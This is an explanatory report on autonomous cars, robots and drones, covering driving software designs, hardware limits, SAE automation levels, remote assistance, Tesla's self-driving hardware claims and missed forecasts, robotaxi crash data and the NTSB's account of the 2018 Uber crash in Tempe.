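# Autonomous vehicles, robots and drones: how AI and hardware have advanced together, how the forecasts fared, and what it takes to show that such machines are safe

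## How a machine drives or handles objects by itself, and what limits it

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings, works out what to do and moves, with no person steering each movement. The term covers driverless cars, some robot arms, humanoid robots and a growing share of drones. In the late 1980s, a small neural network called ALVINN already turned pictures of a road into steering commands, but large-scale use is much more recent. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its driverless taxis have covered more than 200 million miles. Factories have used robot arms for far longer, but mostly to repeat fixed movements. Picking up an unfamiliar object in an untidy room is a newer and in some ways harder problem.

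Engineers and executives have predicted dates for all of these machines, often confidently. For each machine, we should therefore ask what people forecast, what better hardware changed (as distinct from better software), and what somebody had to prove about safety before the machine could work without a person watching over it.

### From sensing to movement

A car, a robot arm and a drone all run the same loop many times a second. When a car comes up behind a cyclist, for example, its sensors record pixels from cameras, distances from laser pulses, and radio echoes. From this data, software works out where the car is on the road, recognises the cyclist, and estimates how far away the cyclist is and how fast they are moving. It then predicts where the cyclist may be over the next several seconds, and a planner picks a path and a speed that leave enough room. A controller converts the plan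 into steering angle, motor power and brake pressure. The loop then starts again, because the cyclist has moved.

A robot arm that reaches for a cup goes through the same stages, with joint sensors added. Unlike a car, which has to avoid contact, the arm must touch the cup in the right place and with the right force, and a camera alone gives little information about force.

### Hand-built modules and learned drivers

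For more than two decades, most developers built this loop as a chain of separate modules, each with its own hand-tuned rules. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) say this design is easy to debug. If the car brakes for no apparent reason, an engineer can check whether the perception module reported an object that was not there or the planner misjudged a real one. They say the design's main problem is the "long tail" of unusual traffic situations, which is endless, so nobody can write a rule for each one.

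The connections between modules also cause problems. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a perception module may score well on object detection even though those scores have little to do with good planning, and that the planner may receive a summary that leaves out information it needs.

The alternative is to train one network end to end, from sensor data to a path or to steering and acceleration. Training then uses errors in the final path to adjust every layer of the network, including those that process the pixels. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, this training usually has two phases. The network first learns to copy competent human drivers. Developers then refine it by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, largely in simulation, and receives rewards for outcomes such as wider safety margins and fewer interventions.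 Roboticists call the resulting mapping from observations to actions a policy.

A system that learns to drive by copying humans has few examples of steering away from the kerb, because human drivers rarely drift towards it. When the system makes a small error, it reaches a situation that is rare in its training data and makes a larger error there, and so on until it leaves the route or hits something. The training data for ChauffeurNet, an earlier learned driver, therefore included artificial disturbances, which gave the network examples of recovery.

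Which design is safer remains in dispute. Waymo argues that a pure end-to-end system risks failures that nobody can explain, and it runs a separate program in the car that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of on-board software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the largest AI models still hallucinate. Nebot and Berrio Perez conclude instead that end-to-end systems trained on data from large fleets had begun to outperform modular ones by 2024–2025. However, much of their case concerns systems that a human driver still supervises, and supervision hides the failures that worry Waymo.

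The two camps overlap in practice. Guan and colleagues note that many systems labelled end-to-end keep maps, object lists or safety filters inside them. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its main model with error signals that run through the whole model, but also makes it output objects and road layout in a form that other software can check. Safety depends on whether a system produces outputs that can be checked and whether anything independent checks them. Waymo describes its checking program as AI-based too, so some of the burden of proof only shifts to that program.

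### What the hardware allows

Time spent in the loop turns into distance on the road. If a car travels at speed v, takes time t from sensing a hazard to braking, and then slows at a constant rate a, it stops after

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

The time t is the latency. At 30 m/s (108 km/h, or 67 mph) with firm braking of 7 m/s², the second term, the braking distance, is 900/14, or about 64 m. Every extra 100 ms of latency adds 3 m to the first term, so a car with half a second of latency needs 79 m in all. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², braking alone takes about 113 m. At half the original speed on a dry road, it takes 16 m, which helps to explain why developers like to start on slow streets in good weather.

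**Sensors** have to detect the hazard from farther away than d. Cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights but must infer distance. Lidar, which times the return of laser pulses, measures shape and distance directly, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Waymo uses all three and calls the combination indispensable. Its mileage shows that the combination can work, but not that cameras alone would fail. Tesla relies on cameras alone, largely because of cost. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that the hardware on a Waymo vehicle costs roughly ten times as much as that on a comparable Tesla.

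**The on-board computer** determines much of the latency and limits the size of the model that can run. Vanhoucke reports in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* that, in Waymo's work on predicting traffic, performance improves with model size, data and the amount of computing at the moment of use. A car cannot add machines to run a larger model, as a data centre can. Nearly all the electricity a processor draws becomes heat, and if the vehicle cannot shed it, the chip has to slow down, which raises the latency. Waymo therefore uses a fast network to fuse sensor data for immediate control, and a slower vision-language model, which interprets images with knowledge drawn from text, to handle rare scenes. For example, the slower model can signal that the car should turn round when a vehicle is burning ahead, even if the lane beside it is clear. Waymo says such a model is too slow to drive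 by itself.

Engineers have three main ways to fit a larger model into the same power budget:

- Smaller number formats. A network consists mostly of stored numbers, its weights. Four billion weights at 16 bits each fill 8 gigabytes; at 8 bits they fill 4, and at 4 bits only 2. The processor moves less data for each decision, which saves time and energy, at the price of rounding errors.
- Distillation. Developers train a large "teacher" model without regard to the car's limits and then train a small "student" to reproduce its outputs. Waymo does this because its teachers are too big to run in the vehicle.
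- Specialised chips. Neural networks spend most of their effort multiplying and adding. A chip with many small circuits for that purpose, and memory close beside them, does more of this work per watt than a general processor, but it is worse at almost everything else.

All three affect safety testing. A student model with 8-bit weights may fail on different inputs from the teacher that did well in the laboratory, so the tests have to cover the version that runs in the machine. Tesla in particular made early promises about how much computing a car needs for full autonomy.

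**Actuators** are the motors, brakes and steering gear that carry out the plan. Together with the tyres' grip, they limit a in the stopping formula, and better software cannot raise that limit. Robots' limits are more varied. An arm may be too weak, too slow or too imprecise for the motion its software has correctly chosen, and hands are a particular difficulty.

**Stored energy** limits how long a machine can run. A small robot that carries 1 kilowatt-hour and draws 400 watts would run for two and a half hours. With a better computer that draws another 100 watts, it would run for two. The same 100 watts would barely shorten the range of a battery car, which needs many kilowatts to hold motorway speed. A drone that carries a larger battery to power the computer also needs more power to lift that battery.

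### Levels, operating conditions and remote help

How much of the driving a system does is a separate question from how well it drives. The usual terms for describing how much it does come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. It starts from the whole driving task, which consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

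| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Handling a failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, person the other | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Person, on request | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
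| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

The main dividing line is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, which this report counts as driver assistance, a person must watch the road throughout, however rarely they need to act. From Level 3 up, hardware and software together perform the entire driving task, and SAE International calls them an automated driving system (ADS). At Level 4, the system must also handle its own failures by bringing the vehicle to a stable stop, called a "minimal risk condition", without relying on a person to step in.

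An automation level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can offer several levels. The manufacturer assigns the level based on which driving tasks it intends the system to do and which it leaves to a person. A road test therefore can't establish the level, and a Level 4 system that drives badly is still Level 4.

The "limited conditions" in the table are the roads, speeds, weather, places and hours for which the developer designed the system. Engineers call these operating conditions the operational design domain. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. A claim that a car "drives itself" means little until someone states these conditions, and a developer can make the technical problem much easier by narrowing them.

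Driverless cars also get help from people elsewhere. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot handle, while the automated driving system keeps driving. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, the person steers or brakes in real time.

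Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote assistants who advise the company's vehicles but do not drive them. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Messages took a median of 150 ms one way to Waymo's American centres and 250 ms to those abroad. By the stopping formula, these delays are too long for the assistants to serve as emergency drivers. A vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 15 m during a 500 ms round trip, before adding the person's reaction time.

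It is less clear how often the cars need this help. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies in 2026, and all seven declined to answer. By Waymo's own figures, seventy people working around the clock supply about 11,800 hours a week, and the fleet gives more than 400,000 rides in that time. Even if every assistant were always busy, helping one car at a time, the average ride would get less than two minutes of help. That rules out constant remote driving but not frequent short questions.

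The line between advising a vehicle and driving it is also less clear in practice than in the definitions. Tesla told the senator's office that its staff can take over a vehicle and drive it remotely at up to 10 mph. At Waymo, only a US-based team that responds to crashes and other incidents can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The safety researcher Philip Koopman suggests in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a Waymo car arguably drops to Level 2 for some tens of seconds while it asks for help. SAE International's example of the bag counts against this view, but SAE also lists recognising objects as a driving subtask, and in that example a person does it. Bad advice can also affect how the car drives. Federal crash investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed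 a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant, even though the company says its system can reject suggestions.

### From one good run to unattended use

Suppose a robot needs 100 steps to clear a kitchen, each step works 99% of the time, and failures are independent. The chance of completing all 100 steps is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. To finish the job 99% of the time, each step must work about 99.99% of the time, which means failing a hundred times less often.

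A demonstration hides this unreliability well. A robot that completes a run without error 37% of the time has a 75% chance of at least one flawless run in three attempts, which is enough for a video. A short live show is hardly more informative. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps in a row 82% of the time, and an audience that sees it succeed has almost no way to distinguish it from one that gets each step right 99.99% of the time.

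Treating errors as independent is a simplification, and the resulting estimate can be too high or too low. In a learned driver, one error tends to lead to another, as described above, so long runs may go worse than the estimate implies. But a robot that notices a failed grasp can try again. If it always notices, and a second try is as likely to succeed as the first, one retry per step raises the overall success rate from 37% to 99%. A robot can pick up a sock it has dropped, but a car can't undo hitting a pedestrian, and this may explain much of the difference between a useful household robot and a safe driverless car.

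Safety assurance means producing evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Developers draw on simulation, closed tracks, analysis of the design and miles on public roads. Some assemble the results into a safety case, which Waymo (2023) describes as a formal explanation, with evidence, of how a company determines that its vehicles are ready to run without a driver. One kind of simulation replays a recorded drive and measures how closely the software's path matches the human driver's. This takes few resources, but the recorded traffic does not react, and the software's mistakes do not affect what happens next. Guan and colleagues therefore consider these scores limited evidence of safety. In closed-loop simulation, other cars respond to what the software does, but the result depends on how realistic their responses are.

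Someone also has to decide how safe is safe enough, and so far the companies have made much of that decision themselves. Waymo (2025) published its criteria partly to show officials and the public how it decides. Companies without a large fleet gather evidence from the road slowly. Waymo's vehicles drive more than four million miles a week, so an error that occurs once in a million miles happens about four times a week. Ten test cars that each drive 500 miles a week would take nearly four years, on average, to encounter it once.

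## Tesla and the claim that cars already sold had the hardware for full autonomy

On 19 October 2016, Tesla (2016) announced that every car it was then building had the hardware for full self-driving. According to The Drive, chief executive Elon Musk told reporters that the hardware was capable of "Level 5 autonomy", which would mean driving wherever a person could. Tesla would deliver the software later over the air, and customers could pay for it in advance in a package that Tesla calls Full Self-Driving (FSD).

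Nobody could test the claim at the time, because nobody knows how much computing a task needs until somebody has written a program that does it. SiliconANGLE's *Tesla now installing self-driving hardware on all new vehicles* (2016) lists the cars' sensors as eight cameras with a range of up to 250 m, twelve ultrasonic sensors for nearby objects and a forward radar. A car at 30 m/s needs about 79 m to stop on a dry road, so the cameras could in principle see far enough. However, the original computer was not powerful enough, and its replacement also fell short.

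### Four generations of computer

| Computer | In cars from | Published figures | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware 2 and 2.5 | 2016–2017 | | Tesla's networks outgrew it by 2019 |
| Hardware 3 | 2019 | 144 trillion operations a second; 72 watts | Musk conceded in 2025 that it needs replacing |
| Hardware 4 (AI4) | 2023 | 32 GB of memory, read at 384 GB a second | Musk says it is sufficient |
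| AI5 | Not yet in cars | About ten times AI4's computing power, according to Musk | Volume production expected around mid-2027 |

When Tesla presented Hardware 3 to investors in April 2019, it said the new computer could process 21 times as many camera frames per second as the old one. Planet Earth and Beyond's *This Could Be A Death Blow For Tesla*, a hostile account, says Tesla replaced the older computer free for people who had bought FSD and asked other owners for $1,500, later $1,000.

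Tesla then sold cars with Hardware 3 for about four years. Musk admitted in January 2025 that these cars would need a new computer too. Futurism's *Elon Musk Admits He Lied to Tesla Customers' Faces for Years* quotes him as saying on an April 2026 earnings call that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD". He named memory bandwidth as the bottleneck.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a processor can fetch stored numbers. A large network's weights do not fit in the small, fast memory on the processor chip, so the processor has to fetch them from separate memory chips each time it runs the network on new images. If the weights fill W gigabytes and the bandwidth is B gigabytes a second, the computer can run the network at most B/W times a second, however fast it multiplies.

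*The HW3 ghost* (Visconti, 2026) gives AI4's memory bandwidth as 384 GB a second and Hardware 3's as about an eighth of that, or 48. If the network's weights fill 4 GB and must be read from memory on each run, AI4 could run the network 96 times a second, or once every 10 ms. Hardware 3 could run it 12 times a second, or once every 83 ms, in which time a car at 30 m/s covers 2.5 m. Engineers can shrink the network until it runs fast enough, but a smaller network may drive less well. A faster processor alone would not help, and software updates cannot increase the memory bandwidth.

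Musk suggested that Tesla might build "microfactories" in large cities to fit Hardware 3 cars with new computers and cameras, and he mentioned a discounted trade-in. The news site Electrek estimates that there are about four million of these cars, though not all their owners bought FSD. Six months later, owners still had no plan or date for the upgrade. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that shareholders had voted a question about the upgrade into fifth place before the October 2026 call. Tesla skipped it but answered lower-ranked questions.

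Musk now makes roughly the same claim about AI4 that he once made about Tesla's earlier hardware. He has better grounds this time, because Tesla runs taxis that use AI4 with nobody in the driver's seat. It had nothing comparable on the road in 2016 or 2019. But those taxis operate in a few cities under limited conditions, so they do not show that AI4 is enough for Level 5.

The AI5 chip is unlikely to settle the matter soon. *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) reports that Tesla finished the design in April 2026 and that Samsung, one of the two manufacturers, finished its own version in July. Musk expects volume production around mid-2027, according to *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC* (Faisal, 2026), but the first chips will go into Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Cars will get AI5 no earlier than 2028, according to reports from Taiwanese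 suppliers that Tesla has not confirmed, cited in Motori Magazine's *Tesla AI5 a Optimus, auto ferme ad AI4*.

Tesla has again had trouble with memory. In April 2026, Visconti reported a plan to double AI4's memory to 64 GB. By November, Musk was saying that higher prices had led Tesla to cut the amount from 32 GB to 24 GB. Arora's *Tesla scraps AI4.5 chip over memory issues* relays a report by The Information that Tesla has cancelled an interim chip because of problems with memory bandwidth and may adapt AI5 and its successor for cars. Reuters could not verify that report.

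### Musk's dates

The hardware claim came with a series of forecasts, which Reuters' *Factbox-Elon Musk’s late and unfulfilled Tesla promises* (2025) traces back to 2015. Hudson Labs (2026), a financial research company, lists 151 public predictions that Musk made about Tesla from February 2019 to May 2026 and checks each against its deadline. The table draws on both, and on CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* for the January 2016 and July 2025 entries.

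| Forecast made | What Musk expected | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Autonomous cars available | 2018 | Missed |
| January 2016 | Owners can summon a car from across the country | 2018 | Missed |
| April 2019 | One million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | Missed; the first ten or so started in June 2025 |
| July 2020 | Basic functions of Level 5 complete | End of 2020 | Missed |
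| October 2020 | Limited test release of FSD | 20 October 2020 | Met on the day |
| January 2021 | FSD more reliable than a human driver | End of 2021 | Missed |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for probably half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |

Hudson Labs lists eleven forecasts about self-driving or robotaxis from February 2019 to January 2021. Ten missed their deadlines. The exception was the test release of October 2020, which only required Tesla to send out software it already had. The scoring is strict in places. Hudson Labs judged Musk's promise of a "feature-complete" system by whether the car could drive unsupervised, while a more generous reader might have checked only whether it had the promised features. But most of the misses do not depend on definitions. For example, Tesla had no robotaxis in 2020, when the forecast was one million.

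Musk's forecast of July 2025 is the most interesting, because Tesla already had a service by then and the forecast covered only five months. At the end of that year, Tesla offered rides in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with an employee in each car. Tesla now runs cars without a supervisor on board in Texas and Florida. Even a service for every resident of those two states would reach only about 16% of Americans, and adding all of California would bring that to about 28%.

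### The robotaxi service

Tesla began paid rides in Austin on 22 June 2025, with ten to twelve Model Y cars and a safety monitor in the front passenger seat of each. It started to remove the monitors on 22 January 2026. By November it was serving five cities in Texas, as well as Miami, Orlando and Tampa. In the Bay Area, a human driver still sits at the wheel. In September, Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, to the fleet. Federal regulators are examining the Cybercab's certification.

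Tesla had 42 vehicles on the Texas register of automated vehicles in late May 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). On 17 November it had 1,507 and Waymo had 1,321, according to the same site's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Registration only permits a company to run a vehicle, and the register does not record how many are carrying passengers.

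Tesla's mileage figures need similar care. It claimed 380,000 miles without a monitor in late July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) and more than one million on 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By 18 October the total was 3.1 million. On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but did not specify whether these included supervised miles (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

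In the 45 days from 3 September to 18 October, the driverless fleet covered about 2.1 million miles, or 47,000 a day. To reach 10 million by 2 December, another 45 days later, it would have needed about 153,000 a day. With some 1,300 vehicles, that comes to about 118 miles per vehicle per day, which a busy taxi can manage. So the claim could be true of driverless miles alone, but only if daily mileage suddenly more than tripled. It seems more likely that Tesla included miles driven with a monitor or driver on board, which are much weaker evidence of whether the system can drive alone.

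### What the crash reports can show

US companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Tesla reported 14 in its robotaxis' first eight months in Austin. Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles of driving by that number to get one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla estimates that the average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. The robotaxis therefore appeared to crash four times as often, even with monitors on board.

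The two figures don't measure the same thing, because robotaxi reports can include a scrape at walking pace that many human drivers would never report. Tesla cites a federal estimate that people don't report 60% of property-damage-only crashes to the police. Estimates of human crash rates therefore vary widely with the adjustment for unreported crashes. The transport researcher David Zipper, whom Fortune (2026) quotes in another article, says nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver.

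By the end of September 2026 the total had risen to 43 reports. According to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), the median speed before impact was 1 mph and none of the crashes happened on a highway. In the newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic of the company counts 19 crashes with monitors and 24 without, and argues that crashes have risen faster than miles driven.

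Tesla's mileage announcements do not support the claim that its driverless cars are getting worse. Nine of the 24 crashes happened by the end of July, when the cars had covered somewhat more than 400,000 miles. The other 15 came in August and September, over roughly 1.5 million miles. The rate therefore fell from about one crash per 50,000 miles to about one per 100,000, though the crash counts are small and the mileage comes from Tesla.

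Tesla prefers to count injuries. Its first robotaxi safety report, which TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) summarises, lists no injuries, no deployed airbags and no struck pedestrians or cyclists in 3.1 million driverless miles. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag deployments and just over 0.5 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over the same distance. If crashes occur independently, human drivers who average λ crashes over that distance would have none with probability e^(−λ). That probability is about 1 in 9,000 for injury crashes and 1 in 60 for airbag deployments. It is nearly 60% for collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, so the lack of these collisions is almost no evidence that the robotaxis are safer than human drivers.

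Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the injury figure. The count may instead be wrong. Motorhead says the federal data include a driverless crash in August or September that put someone in hospital. AutoGuide lists a September injury crash in Austin among those of cars with test drivers, and it is unclear whether this is the same crash. Even one injury would be far below 9.1, so it matters more that the benchmark may be unsuitable. A fair comparison needs human drivers on the same slow streets, at the same hours and in the same weather, and only 113,000 of Tesla's miles were in rain.

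Motorhead also found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving the car. In at least four, the car had stopped or could not continue on its own before the operator took over. Under SAE International's definitions, such help does not by itself disqualify a Level 4 system, as long as the car can reach a safe stop without it. But these cases show that the cars still get into situations their software can't get them out of. Motorhead reports that none of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a remote operator driving at the time of the crash.

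### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

The dispute over sensors also bears on Tesla's 2016 promise. If full autonomy needs lidar, no Tesla sold to a customer since then has had the necessary hardware, and upgrading their computers would not be enough. Tesla therefore has a large financial interest in cameras being sufficient, though that doesn't make its arguments wrong.

In 2016 Tesla praised forward radar as a second source of information that also worked in bad weather, but it began to leave radar out of new cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Musk had dismissed lidar in 2019 as "a fool's errand". His main argument is that people drive by sight, and roads, signs and signals are made for eyes. On this view, a network that understands camera images well enough can work out distance from them, while one that does not will drive badly even with perfect distance measurements.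 He has also argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software must decide which to rely on when their readings conflict.

The argument for using several kinds of sensors is that they fail in different ways. Low sun can blind a camera but has little effect on radar. Suppose cameras miss one hazard in 10,000 and lidar misses one in 100. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss only one hazard in a million. In practice the gain is smaller because the misses are not fully independent: thick fog, for example, degrades both cameras and lidar.

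Musk's objection is partly valid. A car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle misses fewer real obstacles, but it also brakes for both sensors' false alarms, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end crash. The car can instead feed all the sensor data at once into a network that can learn when each sensor is reliable, as Waymo does. Disagreement between the sensors can also be a useful warning that the car should slow down.

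Cost used to be Tesla's simplest argument against lidar, but the price of the sensors alone can no longer explain why a new robotaxi has none. Waymo said in 2017 that a top-of-the-range lidar had cost $75,000 in 2009 and that it had cut this by more than 90%. In 2024 the Chinese manufacturer Hesai announced a unit for ordinary cars at under $200. The older lidar scanned the full circle from the roof, while Hesai's covers only part of it. Four such units would add about $800 to a car, or less than 3% of the $29,990 that Tesla asks for a Cybercab. Installing and cleaning them, and processing their data, would add to that cost.

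Tesla's driverless miles show that cameras alone can be enough on slow streets in mostly dry weather. The case for lidar and radar is strongest at high speed, in the dark and in bad weather. Tesla reports 862,000 miles at night, a respectable start, but its record in rain is short, and its driverless crash reports include no highway driving.

### Miles between interventions

Crashes are rare, so people who follow Tesla's progress often count interventions, or disengagements, in which the driver takes over from the system. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, used such data to compare FSD with AI systems that write software, solve mathematics problems and operate computers. METR measures progress by a system's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the system completes half the time.

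For driving, METR took the average distance between disengagements from FSD Tracker, a website that collects reports from volunteer drivers through surveys and two apps. METR left out software versions with too few miles, gave city and highway driving equal weight, and converted distance into time at 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. It then multiplied the average time by ln 2 (about 0.69) to get the time horizon, the length of drive a system has a 50% chance of finishing without a disengagement. This assumes that disengagements come at a constant rate. If the average time between them is k, the chance of driving for a time t without one is e^(−t/k), which equals one half when t = k·ln 2. A system with one disengagement an hour on average therefore has a time horizon of about 42 minutes.

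METR found that FSD's horizon doubled about every 20 months, while horizons in software and reasoning doubled every two to six months. METR calls its estimates noisy and says Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so FSD's trend may not represent the best self-driving systems.

The data have other weaknesses. METR warns that people may use FSD mainly where they know it works well. The volunteers are also unlikely to be typical owners. Some take over when the car is slow or in the wrong lane, others only when they fear a crash, and the tracker can mix the two kinds of intervention. Drivers who grow to trust the system may also wait longer before stepping in, which would raise the miles between interventions even if the software stayed the same. But drivers may respond to better software by trying it on harder roads, which would hide some of the improvement.

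A small error in the measured doubling time can move a forecast by years. Suppose a car needs help every 229 miles and the goal is 229,000 miles, Tesla's figure for the distance an average driver covers between minor collisions. That thousandfold improvement takes about ten doublings. If each takes four months, as in the faster software domains, the car gets there in a little over three years. At 18 months per doubling it takes 15 years, and at METR's 20 months nearly 17.

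The estimate depends just as much on the choice of goal. Most interventions do not prevent a crash. If only one in a hundred does, the car in this example would crash every 22,900 miles without its driver and would need a tenfold improvement to match human drivers. That takes 3.3 doublings, or about five and a half years at METR's rate. Tesla removed the safety monitors from its taxis only six months after METR published this slow trend. It could because it chose the streets, kept speeds low and had remote operators ready, so the taxis did not need a system a thousand times better than the one in customers' cars.

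On the October 2026 call that Lambert describes, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said unsupervised driving would come to customers' cars with the next major version of FSD, around the second quarter of 2027. At METR's rate, the distance between interventions would grow only about 2.3-fold from mid-2025 to mid-2027. To meet the date, Tesla would need much faster progress or tight limits on where the cars may drive themselves, though owners want a system that works on the roads they use. Teslarati reports that the first deliveries of Cybercabs to private owners will be in the five Texas cities where the robotaxis already run, which suggests that Tesla will rely on such limits.

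## The Uber crash of 2018 and the Cruise crash of 2023

Tesla put safety monitors in its first robotaxis and later removed them. Two crashes involving other companies' cars show how self-driving can fail with and without a monitor on board. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a trained operator sat in the driver's seat. In 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove on and dragged her along the road.

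### Tempe: 5.6 seconds

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system hit her at 39 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 m) away. At 44 mph, firm braking of 7 m/s² would have stopped the car in about 28 m.

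| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
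| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency, withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, starts a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

To predict where an object would go, Uber's software combined its recent positions with a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would probably continue along that lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated Herzberg as a new object. It then predicted that she would stay where she was or, once a classification had lasted for a moment, that she would travel along the lane. She was walking across the road, and none of the predictions included that movement.

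Uber's software could have avoided this crash without recognising the woman as a pedestrian. If it had kept her earlier positions, it could have worked out that something was moving towards the car's lane. Developers expect a system under test to be uncertain about how to label objects, and the NTSB criticises Uber for failing to manage that risk. The software also never assigned pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, although Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing there.

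When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance would have required braking at about 8.4 m/s². Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Braking would therefore have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the 7 m/s² limit, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact.

Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software used the second to check the hazard and give the operator time to take over, but it did not alert the operator that the second had begun. If braking within the permitted limit could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car only slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

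Even if braking had not prevented the crash, it could have made it less severe. After the crash, Uber raised its limit on how quickly braking could increase to 20 m/s³. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, under that limit and at no more than 7 m/s², it would have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph, with roughly a third of the energy it actually had.

The Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system braked 1.4 seconds before the car would have hit Herzberg. It avoided her in 17 of 20 variations of her path, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other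 three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research in Britain repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

### A person as the backup

Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies that its software could not. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before. Her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. It names the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

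The operator's distraction explains this crash, but replacing her would not have solved the problem. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. On the night of the crash, she was looking down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. Earlier that night she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash happened, without incident. Research that NTSB cites finds that people are worse at noticing a system's failures when those failures are rare. NTSB had already found that ordinary motorists relied too much on automation in two crashes of cars with Level 2 driver assistance.

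This effect can cancel out improvements in the software. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its operator catches 99% of them, so that one gets through every 100,000 miles. If better software makes errors ten times rarer, but the operator grows bored and catches only 90%, one error still gets through every 100,000 miles.

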